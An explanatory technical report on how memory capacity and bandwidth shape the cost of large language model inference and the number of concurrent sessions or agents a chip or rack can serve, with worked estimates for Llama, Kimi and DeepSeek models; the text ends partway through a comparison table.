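# How memory bandwidth limits inference economics and the number of AI agents that can run at once

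## What a language model reads from memory when it writes

Inference is the use of a trained AI model to produce output. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, the cost and speed of inference often depend more on memory than on how fast a chip can calculate. Both the amount of data that fits close to the processor and the speed at which the processor can read it matter. Memory also limits how many conversations a given number of chips can run at once, or how many AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own. Economists need that number to forecast the effect of AI on labour, and researchers need it to study what a very large population of AI workers could do.

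### Tokens, keys and values

A language model works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip research institute imec, gives the example of "Once upon a midnight", after which a model that has learned Poe's "The Raven" will give "dreary" a high probability.

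The model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the learned numbers that are the same for every user. Llama 3 8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published, has 8 billion of them. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 16 gigabytes (GB).

To continue a text, a language model needs information from the earlier tokens as well as its weights. In "Anna put the milk back in the fridge because it was getting", the model has to connect "it" with "milk" before it can suggest "warm". It makes such connections through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what information would be relevant at that position, the key encodes what information the token can provide, and the value holds the information itself. The model compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens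 up to that point, turns the matches into percentages, and adds up the values in those proportions.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows. A program could recompute them at every step, but by the ten-thousandth token it would be repeating the work for nearly ten thousand tokens. Serving software therefore stores them in a KV cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates that each token in Llama 3 8B adds about 0.13 megabytes (MB) to the cache, a large amount for a few letters of text. The cache grows in proportion to the context length, the number of tokens the session holds, at a rate that depends on the model's design.

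A request passes through two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel and fills the cache. During decode, it writes its output one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before. For each output token, the processor has to read the session's entire cache and the model's weights (all of them, in an ordinary "dense" model). The two stages use the hardware so differently that operators often run them on separate servers, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

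### Capacity, bandwidth and the tiers of memory

Memory capacity is the number of bytes a memory can hold, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that can move between the memory and the processor each second. A memory with less capacity can have much more bandwidth. Ma and Patterson compare an ordinary 64 GB server memory module, which delivers 51 GB per second, with a 48 GB stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which delivers 1,638 GB per second, 32 times as much. Both use DRAM, the standard technology for a computer's working memory, but manufacturers stack the HBM chips and mount them beside the processor, with 2,048 data connections per stack in the current generation.

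SRAM is faster still, but it is built into the processor chip itself, where it takes up space that could hold circuits that calculate. Flash, the storage in solid-state drives, is the slowest tier. The table lists one current product for each tier. The figures for the three faster tiers come from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. Its Groq 3 LPU is a processor built around SRAM, its Rubin GPU is the main chip of its newest racks, and its Vera CPU is the general-purpose processor that accompanies Rubin. For flash, Toledo's *Micron 9650 SSD, the world's first PCIe® Gen6 SSD* gives the speed of Micron's 9650 drive, and StorageReview's *Micron 9650 NVMe SSD Enters Mass Production* gives its capacity. The last column is capacity divided by bandwidth.

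| Tier | Product | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 3 microseconds |
| HBM | Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 milliseconds |
| Ordinary DRAM | Vera CPU | up to 1.5 TB | up to 1.2 TB/s | 1.25 seconds |
| Flash | Micron 9650 | up to 30.72 TB | 28 GB/s | 18 minutes |

A language model has to read everything again for each token, so these differences greatly affect its speed. The 16 GB of Llama 3 8B would take 0.8 milliseconds to read from Rubin's HBM, 13 milliseconds from Vera's DRAM and more than half a second from the flash drive. Holding it in SRAM would take 32 Groq chips. Flash also wears out with repeated writing. Ma and Patterson see a future for faster kinds of flash in storing weights, which do not change during inference, but rule it out for the KV cache, which changes with every token. Most large models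 therefore run mainly from HBM, the only tier in the table with both hundreds of gigabytes per chip and many terabytes per second.

### The two limits on every step

Whether memory or calculation holds up a step depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations done per byte read from memory. Chips read and calculate at the same time, so a step takes at least as long as the slower of the two activities:

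step time ≥ the larger of (bytes read ÷ bandwidth) and (calculations ÷ calculation speed)

Engineers call this the roofline model. A step is memory bound when reading takes longer, and compute bound when calculating does.

NVIDIA's H100 chip, from 2022, for example, is listed by the company with 80 GB of HBM and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second. At 16-bit precision, it can perform about 990 trillion calculations per second. Dividing that speed by the bandwidth gives the balance point, which Singh puts at about 295 calculations per byte. When a task requires fewer calculations per byte, the processor is idle part of the time.

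Decode for a single session is far below it. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and occupies two bytes, so the intensity is 1. For Llama 3 8B on an H100 the two limits work out as follows:

- Reading: 16 GB ÷ 3.35 TB per second = 4.8 milliseconds.
- Calculating: 16 billion calculations ÷ 990 trillion per second = 0.016 milliseconds.

Reading the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, so it limits one session to at most about 210 tokens per second and leaves the arithmetic units working for about a third of one per cent of the time. Real systems are slower because no software reaches the full rated bandwidth. The chip cannot avoid these reads by storing the weights in its main on-chip cache between steps, because the cache holds only 50 MB, according to NVIDIA, or roughly a three-hundredth of what the model needs.

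On the same chip, prefill for a prompt of 4,096 tokens is compute bound. The processor reads the weights once and uses them for all 4,096 tokens. Reading still takes 4.8 milliseconds, but the calculations now take at least 66 milliseconds. The chip can read prompts at up to about 60,000 tokens per second, nearly 300 times as fast as it can write for one session.

Newer chips do not automatically close this gap. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022, the speed of NVIDIA's chips at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Storing the same weights in 8 bits would help more directly, by halving the reading time and doubling the ceiling to about 420 tokens per second. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *Memory bound vs compute bound*, a glossary entry from a chip research firm, lists such compression among the ways to speed up decode.

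Calculation speed alone is therefore a poor measure of how much inference a stock of chips can do. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for the research organisation Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw capacity for 8-bit calculation had grown 2.6-fold.

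### Why several sessions cost little more than one

Once a chip has read a weight from memory, it can use that weight in calculating the next token for many sessions before fetching another. The extra arithmetic adds almost no time because the processor would otherwise be idle. Operators therefore serve sessions in batches, generating one new token for each session in every step. If the chip had to read only the weights, an H100 could serve about 295 sessions in one step before calculation took as long as reading.

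All sessions share the weights, but each has its own cache, and the processor must read every cache. Adding sessions increases calculations and cache bytes in the same proportion, so the intensity of attention does not change. Singh estimates it at 1 calculation per byte in the basic design and 8 in a common design that uses each stored key and value for eight queries, both far below 295.

How this plays out depends on context length. For Llama 3 8B, Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give a cache of 0.54 GB for a session of about 4,000 tokens. With that figure, the two-limit rule yields these ceilings for an H100:

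| Sessions in the batch | Data read per step | Step time | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 GB | 4.9 ms | 203 | 203 |
| 8 | 20.3 GB | 6.1 ms | 165 | 1,320 |
| 32 | 33.2 GB | 9.9 ms | 101 | 3,230 |
| 119 | 79.9 GB | 23.9 ms | 42 | 4,990 |

Increasing the number of sessions from one to eight lengthens each step by less than a quarter and multiplies total output per second by 6.5. Increasing it from 32 to 119 raises output by only about half, and each user's text arrives at less than half the speed. The 80 GB of memory is full at 119 sessions, or sooner in practice because the software also needs working space. Even at 119 sessions, the calculations take only about 2 of the step's 24 milliseconds, so the chip in this example runs out of memory capacity long before it reaches the limit of its computing speed.

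Measurements on much larger models show the same kind of gain. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.6 B200 vs GB200* benchmarks a large Chinese model on NVIDIA's B200, a successor to the H100. The cost per million tokens falls from $0.772 with about 2 sessions running to $0.301 with about 45 and $0.128 with about 204, so running about a hundred times as many sessions cuts the cost per token to a sixth. Operators have to trade cost against speed, because larger batches lower the cost per token but slow down each session. Longer contexts make this tradeoff worse, because their caches leave room for fewer sessions and give the processor more to read for each.

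### Replicas, sessions, agents and worker-equivalents

Arguments about large numbers of AI "copies" often slide between quantities that can differ more than a thousandfold on the same hardware.

A replica is one full set of weights loaded on hardware, and a session is one running context with its own KV cache. The H100 in the example holds one replica and up to 119 sessions. Each additional session needs half a gigabyte for its cache but shares the same weights. In most forecasts, "copies" refers to sessions, so dividing the world's chip memory by the size of a model would count replicas and miss nearly all the sessions.

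An agent is a model working through a task over many steps with tools. NVIDIA describes such work as a chain of dozens to hundreds of model calls, each passing on a growing context, with steps such as compiling code or searching a database in between. One agent may start sub-agents, each with its own session. While an agent waits for a program to finish, it produces no tokens, but its cache can still occupy memory. *AgentX InferenceXv3* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, many-turn agent sessions now dominate inference traffic. Hardware tests have also begun to measure capacity in agents. The benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replays recorded work by coding agents and measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

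A worker-equivalent is the amount of model output assumed to match one human worker's day, and it depends heavily on how human work is converted into tokens. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses two conversions, and the highest resulting figure is 33 times the lowest. The first assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on software tasks that take a person an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on such a task, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day's work.

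An H100 running its full batch could write about 430 million tokens in 24 hours, which these conversions equate to anywhere from 54 to about 1,800 workers. Neither figure describes a real workforce, because an 8-billion-parameter model could not do the work that GPT-5 does with the same number of tokens. The figures differ only because the conversions do, since both count the same output from one replica of the model on one chip.

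## Kimi K2.6 on one 72-GPU rack: how many sessions run at once

The largest models need far more memory than one chip has, so operators spread them over many chips that work as a single machine. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies the two-limit rule to Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on a GB200 NVL72, an NVIDIA rack that joins 72 chips by fast links. Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on Epoch's index when Epoch published the estimate in May 2026, and Moonshot has since released a larger model, Kimi K3. Closed models may differ from both in ways that outsiders cannot check.

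Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion weights, which occupy 500 GB at 4 bits each. It is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only 32 billion weights, but different tokens use different ones, and a step that serves many sessions reads nearly all of them. The rack has 13.4 TB of HBM with a combined bandwidth of 576 TB per second. It can perform 720 quadrillion calculations per second at 4-bit precision and half as many at 8-bit.

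The KV cache is small for a model of this size. Kimi stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per token in each layer, rather than separate keys and values for each of the layer's 64 parallel attention heads. This method is called multi-head latent attention (MLA). At one byte per number and 61 layers, the cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, roughly a quarter of what the far smaller Llama 3 8B needs. A session of 8,000 tokens takes 0.28 GB and one of 128,000 tokens takes 4.5 GB.

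Epoch's standard request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Two longer versions, with 25,000 and 128,000 tokens of input, represent requests from agents. Each user must receive at least 35 tokens per second, which is about the speed of Moonshot's own service.

### The time each request takes

During prefill, every input token passes through the active weights and attends to the tokens before it:

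prefill calculation time = input tokens × [2 × active weights ÷ 4-bit speed + 2 × (key length + value length) × average context × heads × layers ÷ 8-bit speed]

Each of Kimi's attention heads uses keys of 192 numbers and values of 128. In an input of 8,000 tokens, the average token attends to 4,000 others. For that input, the rack spends 0.71 milliseconds on computation with the weights and 0.22 on attention, a total of 0.93, which Epoch rounds to 1. Reading the weights from memory takes 0.87 milliseconds, but the rack does that once for the whole batch, and writing the new cache adds almost nothing. Prefill is therefore compute bound for any batch of more than one request.

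For decode, the reading time grows with the number of output tokens:

decode reading time = output tokens × (weights + sessions × average cache) ÷ bandwidth

For 1,000 output tokens, this gives 868 milliseconds for the weights and another 0.52 for each session. The arithmetic takes much less time. The software folds the unpacking of the compressed lists into the model's weights in advance and compares queries with the compressed lists directly, so it doesn't have to unpack them into full keys and values again for every token. The compressed lists are longer than a single head's keys and values, so each comparison takes about 3.4 times as much arithmetic. Even so, the arithmetic totals only 0.29 milliseconds per session, with 0.09 for the weights and 0.20 for attention.

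Epoch gives this last figure as 0.3 milliseconds in its derivation but as 0.5 when adding up the totals. The formula supports 0.3. The 0.5 would be right if attention ran at 16-bit precision, which doubles the time attention takes and brings the sum to 0.49. *The economics of speculative decoding*, a technical essay from August 2026, says attention usually stays at 16 bits even when the cache and the rest of the model use fewer, because its results are more sensitive to rounding. So 0.5 may be closer to practice, although Epoch says it assumes 8 bits.

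### Chunked prefill and the crossover

Chunked prefill uses the arithmetic that decode leaves idle. The software cuts incoming prompts into slices and processes a slice in the same step that writes the next token for sessions already under way. If the overlap is perfect, the time for a full cycle of *B* sessions, each with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, depends only on which resource has more work in total:

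cycle time = the larger of 1.22 × *B* and 869 + 0.52 × *B* milliseconds

Adding sessions increases output until calculation takes longer than reading from memory. Epoch puts this crossover at about 870 sessions, using 1.5 milliseconds of calculation per session. Using 0.3 instead of 0.5 for decode raises it to about 1,090, and using unrounded inputs raises it to about 1,230. Using 16-bit attention throughout lowers it to about 770. The estimates vary this much because the crossover is calculated by dividing 869 by the difference between two similar numbers, so "around a thousand" is the best way to describe it.

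The rack can also serve more sessions than the crossover number. At the crossover, each user would still receive several hundred tokens per second, far more than the required 35, so an operator could keep adding sessions and divide the same total output among more of them. About 40,000 sessions of this length fit in the rack's memory, so capacity would not soon limit the number.

Longer inputs lower the crossover, because the computation for attention during prefill grows with the square of the input length, while the cache grows only in proportion to it. At 25,000 tokens, Epoch puts the crossover at 130 sessions, using a more detailed version of the rule in which attention overlaps less well with other work. The simple rule gives about 250. Under both rules, the rack reaches its compute limit with far fewer sessions than it does with short prompts, even though people usually describe this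 workload as limited by memory.

Real servers do not achieve perfect overlap. Quilici and colleagues describe a case in which some chips kept processing slices of long prompts first, while sessions on other chips waited to generate tokens. Forcing the server to alternate between the two raised output by 141 per cent on their agent benchmark, but increased the median wait for a first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Running prefill and decode on separate chips avoids such interruptions but leaves the decode chips' spare arithmetic capacity unused.

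### What guessing ahead adds

Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes over memory. A small draft model, or an extra module built into the main one, guesses the next few tokens. The main model checks all the guesses in a single pass and keeps them up to the first mistake, so the quality of the output does not change. If each guess has the same chance *a* of being right and the draft contains *g* guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is:

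tokens per pass = (1 − *a*^(*g*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6*, a set of tested configurations for the model, uses three guesses and assumes 2.49 tokens per pass, which means each guess is right about 69 per cent of the time. Epoch assumes that the best current methods triple decode throughput at a given batch size. Guessing doesn't speed up prefill, so Epoch estimates the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times.

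Tests on the previous version of the model suggest the same. In NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark*, 24 chips served agents with contexts of about 200,000 tokens. The chosen setting ran 8 sessions at about 105 tokens per second each without speculative decoding, and 24 sessions at about 95 with it. NVIDIA did not compare the two at equal load, so part of that gain comes from the larger batch.

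However, a pass that checks four tokens does four tokens' worth of arithmetic for every session, and MLA leaves little computing capacity to spare. All 64 heads use the same compressed list, so attention does about 240 calculations for each byte it reads, compared with 1 or 8 in the designs that Singh describes. *The economics of speculative decoding* makes this calculation for a DeepSeek model whose attention has the same dimensions as Kimi's. The balance point of NVIDIA's B200 chip at 16 bits is 281 calculations per byte, so checking even one guess pushes attention past that point. The essay concludes that a speculated token then costs nearly as much as an ordinary one.

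That conclusion assumes that chips reach their rated speeds. If memory falls further short of its rating than arithmetic does, as Epoch's measurements suggest, chips have more spare arithmetic capacity than their specifications imply. With Epoch's efficiencies, the balance point is about 610, so one guess would still add almost no time, but three would add a noticeable amount.

### Fitting the estimate to real runs

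Epoch calibrated its formulas by fitting three numbers to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same core design as K2.6. In the best fit, chips reached 65 per cent of their rated calculation speed and 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The bandwidth figure is lower than Epoch expected, but it also reflects the time chips spend sending data to one another, which the formulas leave out.

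The fixed delay of 5 milliseconds covers coordination between chips, scheduling and uneven loads among the experts. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule with an added delay to study the limits of future hardware. It assumes three synchronisations per layer, at 1.5 microseconds each, for large groups of chips. For Kimi's 61 layers, that would come to less than 0.3 milliseconds, so better software and networking could in principle remove most of the delay.

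After calibration, Epoch's estimate for the standard request falls from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second for the rack, or about 11,400 sessions at 35 tokens per second each. Calibration also raises the crossover, the number of sessions above which calculation takes longer than reading, because it more than triples reading time but adds only about half to calculation time. Each session now takes 1.88 milliseconds of calculation and 1.73 of reading. Without speculative decoding, the crossover would be nearly 19,000 sessions. A threefold gain from speculative decoding brings it back down to about 740.

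Measurements suggest that Epoch's figure of 400,000 tokens per second is too high for today's racks. In SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, updated in August 2026, the same rack with the same request size processes 4,594 input and output tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens per second. Output alone comes to about 37,000 tokens per second across 72 chips, one eleventh of Epoch's figure. A second SemiAnalysis comparison shows about 1,203 sessions at 64 tokens per second each, or 77,000 in total, although it counts chips differently when prefill and decode run separately. The stricter speed targets explain only a little of the gap. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*, relaxing the target from 50 to 30 tokens per second raised throughput on the newer Kimi K3 by 36 per cent.

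Epoch acknowledges that the largest Kimi runs in its data used far fewer chips than a full rack, so its headline figure is an extrapolation. The calibration does better on smaller groups of chips. NVIDIA tested K2.6 with 64 agent sessions on 16 B200 chips, split into four replicas of four chips each, with a median input of 64,000 tokens. Epoch's three numbers predict about 41 tokens per second for each session, and NVIDIA measured 55.5. An underestimate makes sense here because, with only 16 sessions per replica, a step does not use every expert, so the chips read less data from memory.

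### Three ceilings at 128,000 tokens

For long sessions, the same numbers give a separate ceiling for each resource.

After the weights are loaded, the rack has 12.9 TB of HBM left, enough for about 2,900 sessions at 4.5 GB each. This assumes that all 72 chips share one copy of the weights. If an operator divided the rack into groups of four, as in NVIDIA's tests, the 18 copies would take up 9 TB and leave room for fewer than 1,000 sessions.

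**Bandwidth.** At 35 tokens per second per session, each step can take 28.6 milliseconds. At 30 per cent efficiency, the rack can read 4.9 TB in that time. The weights take up half a terabyte of this, which leaves enough for the caches of about 980 sessions. Subtracting the fixed delay of 5 milliseconds lowers the limit to about 790. Speculative decoding, at 2.49 tokens per step, would raise it to about 2,400 if reading memory still took longer than checking the guessed tokens, or to about 1,700 if 16-bit attention made the checking take longer. A threefold gain without making each step longer would allow about 3,000 sessions, slightly more than fit in memory.

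This ceiling depends heavily on speed. At 100 tokens per second without speculative decoding, the fixed delay takes up half of each 10-millisecond step and reading the weights takes up most of the rest, leaving time for only about 80 sessions.

**Calculation.** The number of sessions that the rack's computing speed allows depends on whether the model has to process the whole input. For a fresh input of 128,000 tokens, prefill takes 68 milliseconds of the rack's time at rated speed, including 57 for attention. Writing 1,000 tokens adds 3 milliseconds. At 65 per cent efficiency, the total is 110 milliseconds. A user who receives 35 tokens per second makes one such request every 28.6 seconds, so the rack can serve about 260 users at once. If the whole input is already in a stored cache, the rack only has to write the output and can serve about 6,000.

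| Limit at 35 tokens per second, before the fixed delay and speculative decoding | Sessions, input processed afresh | Sessions, input from a stored cache |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Bandwidth | 980 | 980 |
| Calculation | 260 | 6,000 |

Epoch's estimates for long requests fit a limit set by calculation speed better than one set by memory bandwidth, although Epoch describes long-context requests, such as those in software engineering, as "more deeply memory-bound" than short ones. Dividing its estimate for inputs of 128,000 tokens among the racks it counts worldwide gives about 10,400 output tokens per second per rack, or some 300 sessions at 35 tokens per second. That is close to the calculation ceiling for fresh inputs and less than a third of the bandwidth ceiling. Epoch also finds that capacity for long requests will grow 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as calculation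 speed, while bandwidth grows 4.1-fold. This is because Epoch treats each request as a single turn with no earlier work to reuse, a simplification it mentions in a footnote.

### Fresh inputs and stored caches

After each tool call, an agent resends its whole history with a little added at the end, and the server can keep the part it has already processed in a cache. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* describes 3.41 million requests from real coding sessions, in which 99 per cent of input tokens came from a cache. In the 393 published sessions, the median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output.

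SemiAnalysis' *AgentX benchmark datasets* illustrates a typical late step in such a session, in which the server takes 234,900 tokens from the cache, processes 1,600 new ones and generates 390. The next table compares that step with Epoch's long request, using the calibrated efficiencies. The table excludes weight reads, which all sessions share.

| Request | Calculation | Reading the KV cache |
|---|---|---|
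| 128,000 tokens processed afresh, 1,000 written | 110 ms | 26 ms |
| 128,000 tokens from cache, 1,000 written | 5 ms | 26 ms |
| Agent step, everything processed afresh, 390 written | 334 ms | 19 ms |
| Same agent step with 234,900 tokens from cache | 8 ms | 19 ms |

For Epoch's fresh request, calculation takes about nine times as long as cache reading at the chips' rated speeds, but only about four times as long after accounting for memory's lower efficiency. With a stored cache, reading takes five times as long as calculation. In the real agent step, reading takes only a little over twice as long as calculation, because each of the 1,600 new tokens has to attend to the other 235,000 in the context, which adds to the calculation.

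Even a small share of new tokens can make a request compute bound. For the median request in the SemiAnalysis data, calculation takes as long as reading from memory at about 6,300 new tokens, or 4 to 5 per cent of the context. An agent that reuses 99 per cent of its context is therefore clearly memory bound. NVIDIA's agent test for Kimi K2.6 assumes 90 per cent reuse of 64,000 tokens, which makes the two times about equal. Sub-agents, which appear in 44 per cent of the published sessions, usually begin with a fresh context. A server whose cache often fails, or whose agents keep starting sub-agents, can therefore be compute bound even when every context is long.

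So the claim that memory limits long contexts holds for agents that return to the same context many times, provided that the server keeps their caches. In the example, using the stored cache cuts the computation for one step about fortyfold, but the caches of waiting agents take up memory. The median pause between requests in the SemiAnalysis data is 3.84 seconds, and about a tenth of the pauses last more than a minute. At 142,000 tokens, each paused Kimi agent has 5 GB of cache, which has to stay in HBM, move to a slower tier or be computed again.

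Moving the cache is usually worthwhile. Quilici and colleagues cite a test in which a server reloaded a 32,000-token prefix from ordinary DRAM in about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. With many agents, though, the transfers need a lot of bandwidth. If 1,000 Kimi agents with median requests wrote at 35 tokens per second and had to fetch their whole cache before every step, they would need about 300 GB per second, the full speed of eleven of the fastest flash drives. *DualPath* (2026) addresses this bottleneck for systems that keep caches in shared storage, where the prefill servers load the stored cache and then pass it to the decode servers.

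When HBM runs short, the server has to fetch more of the cache from DRAM. Quilici and colleagues ran agent traffic through DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open model, on one group of eight B300 chips and another of eight B200 chips. The B300 group had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, and with 384 agents running, 91 per cent of the input tokens came from the cache in HBM. The B200 chips have two thirds as much HBM, which left room for only about 22 million tokens after the weights. With 196 agents, 73 per cent of the input tokens came from the cache in HBM, and the server had to fetch nearly another 20 per cent from DRAM.

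Extra memory capacity can raise throughput by more than the increase in capacity. The GB300 rack has about 50 per cent more HBM than the GB200 rack and the same bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *Memory bandwidth* reports up to 2.83 times the throughput for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the GB300. It attributes the gain to configurations that do not fit in the GB200's memory, although the GB300 also calculates faster at 4 bits. For the smaller Kimi K2.6, with short requests, the gain was only 22 per cent.

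Shorter contexts allow many more agents. NVIDIA reports that in Artificial Analysis' benchmark, with a target of 30 tokens per second, a GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro supported 57.5 agents per chip, or about 4,100 per rack. The benchmark's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* gives the average input length as about 27,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the median in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions.

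## The memory one long session needs in different model designs

How much memory an agent with a long history needs depends mostly on how its model stores keys and values. For a session of one million tokens, about 750,000 words, the KV cache takes 516 GB in Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, and 0.89 GB in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek put into service in September 2026. Some designs reduce the data the server has to store, so more sessions fit in memory, while others reduce the data it has to read for each new token, so each session runs faster. The comparison uses a million tokens for every model, although several have lower official limits (128,000 for Llama 3.1).

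### Grouped attention and the size formula

For a model that stores ordinary keys and values, the size of the cache follows from four numbers in its specification:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head dimension is the length of each list. In the original form of attention, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads use the same stored pair. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 query heads each, but only 8 KV heads, according to Singh, and a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits per value, the formula gives:

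2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token

A million tokens therefore take 516 GB, more than the combined HBM of six H100 chips, not counting the weights. Without grouping, the same session would need 16 times as much, or 8.3 TB. Llama 2 13B, an older model with a thirtieth of the weights and no grouping, needs 0.82 MB per token, more than the 405B model. Each decode step reads the whole cache, so grouping reduces the bytes read by the same factor as the bytes stored.

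### Latent attention

In latent attention, which Kimi K2.6 uses, the 576 numbers per layer consist of 512 for content and 64 for the token's position. All heads share them, so the number of heads drops out of the formula:

bytes per token = layers × 576 × bytes per value

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 61 layers. At 16 bits, its cache takes 70,272 bytes per token, or 70 GB for a million tokens. Kimi K2.6 also has 61 layers, and at 8 bits its cache takes half as much memory, 35 GB for a million tokens. If Kimi stored full keys and values for its 64 heads, the cache would be 36 times as large.

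Latent attention also cuts storage and reading equally, but requires more arithmetic per byte. Its effect on quality is hard to isolate in these models because DeepSeek and Moonshot trained them with latent attention from the start, so there are no otherwise identical models with full keys and values to compare them with.

### Sparse attention and compressed history

All these models read every stored token at every step, even though most of a long history is irrelevant to the next word. DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, introduced a form of sparse attention that reads only some of the stored tokens. Each layer stores a short index key for every token alongside the main cache. A small component called the indexer scores the current token against all the index keys, and the main attention reads only the tokens with the highest scores.

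This reduces reading but not storage. A later step may select any token, so the server has to keep them all, and the index takes up extra space. Reading also still grows with the length of the session, because the indexer scans all of its own keys.

DeepSeek's next generation also shortens the stored history. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that alternates between two kinds of layer. One merges every 4 tokens into a single entry and selects among the entries as V3.2 does. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, since few remain. Every layer also keeps the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. A single list serves as both key and value, which removes the factor of 2 from the formula.

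The larger version, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 30 layers that merge 4 tokens and 31 that merge 128. Each entry has 512 numbers, of which 448 take one byte and 64 take two, for a total of 576 bytes. An index key has 128 numbers at 4 bits, or 64 bytes. Leaving out small scaling factors and the fixed window of recent tokens, the cache comes to:

30 × (576 + 64) ÷ 4 + 31 × 576 ÷ 128 ≈ 4,940 bytes per token

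The cache for a million tokens takes 4.9 GB. This agrees with DeepSeek's own comparison, in which the cache is about 2 per cent the size of a common grouped design's and 10 per cent the size of V3.2's. At that second ratio, V3.2 would need about 49 GB.

For each new token at this length, V4 Pro reads about 0.64 GB, or 13 per cent of what it stores. Scanning the index accounts for three quarters of that reading. The 1,024 entries that each selecting layer picks add up to only 18 MB.

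Merging tokens into a compressed entry loses some of their fine detail, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out. Sparse selection in V3.2 loses nothing permanently, because a token skipped at one step is still available at the next.

### Hybrids with linear attention

Linear attention replaces the growing list with a fixed-size table in each head. For every new token, the layer looks up the value already stored under the token's key, compares it with the new value and writes the difference back, while older information gradually fades. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes this procedure for Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's version of linear attention. State-space layers also keep a fixed-size state, so their memory needs can be calculated the same way.

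A linear layer's fixed-size table cannot hold an unlimited history exactly, so developers mix linear layers with ordinary ones. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers as linear and 24 as latent attention. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) gives 576 numbers per token for each latent layer in Moonshot's experimental model Kimi Linear. If K3's latent layers store the same amount, K3 needs 13.8 kB per token at 8 bits, or 14 GB for a million tokens. That is 40 per cent of what K2.6 needs, although K3 has nearly three times as many weights.

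The linear layers need little memory. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head keeps one 128-by-128 matrix. If each layer had 100 heads, a round number used for illustration, all 69 layers would need about 0.23 GB at 16 bits per number, whether the session had a thousand tokens or a million.

Hybrids reduce both storage and reading, because their linear layers have no long cache to store or read. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the method reduced memory in Kimi Linear by up to 75 per cent and raised output speed up to sixfold at a million tokens. A survey, *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), finds that Kimi Linear did better than a model with full attention throughout, but needed about one full-attention layer in four to keep information flowing across the whole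 text. Quality also varies between kinds of linear layer. When the developers of AliceAI replaced an earlier kind with Moonshot's in models of 5 to 15 billion weights, mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

### Sharing across layers

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the smallest cache of the models compared here, because most of its layers store no long-range cache of their own. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it has 40 layers, the first two of which see only the last 128 tokens. Of the other 38, just four create a cache that covers the whole context, and the remaining 34 reuse one of those four. Three of the four merge two tokens into one entry, and the fourth keeps an entry for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. The model stores nearly everything at 4 bits. With scaling factors, an entry takes 288 bytes and its index key 68:

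(3 × ½ + 1) × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

Sharing mainly saves storage, because each of the 38 layers still reads 512 selected entries, even when another layer created them. But 30 of the layers reuse an earlier layer's selection, so they don't scan the index. Four more search only a shortlist of up to 16,384 entries. At a million tokens, one decode step reads about 0.18 GB, again mostly for the index.

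The next table compares the designs. Its reading figure for V3.2 assumes index keys of 128 bytes in each of 61 layers.

| Model | Design | Stored for a million tokens | Read per new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | grouped, 16 bits | 516 GB | 516 GB |
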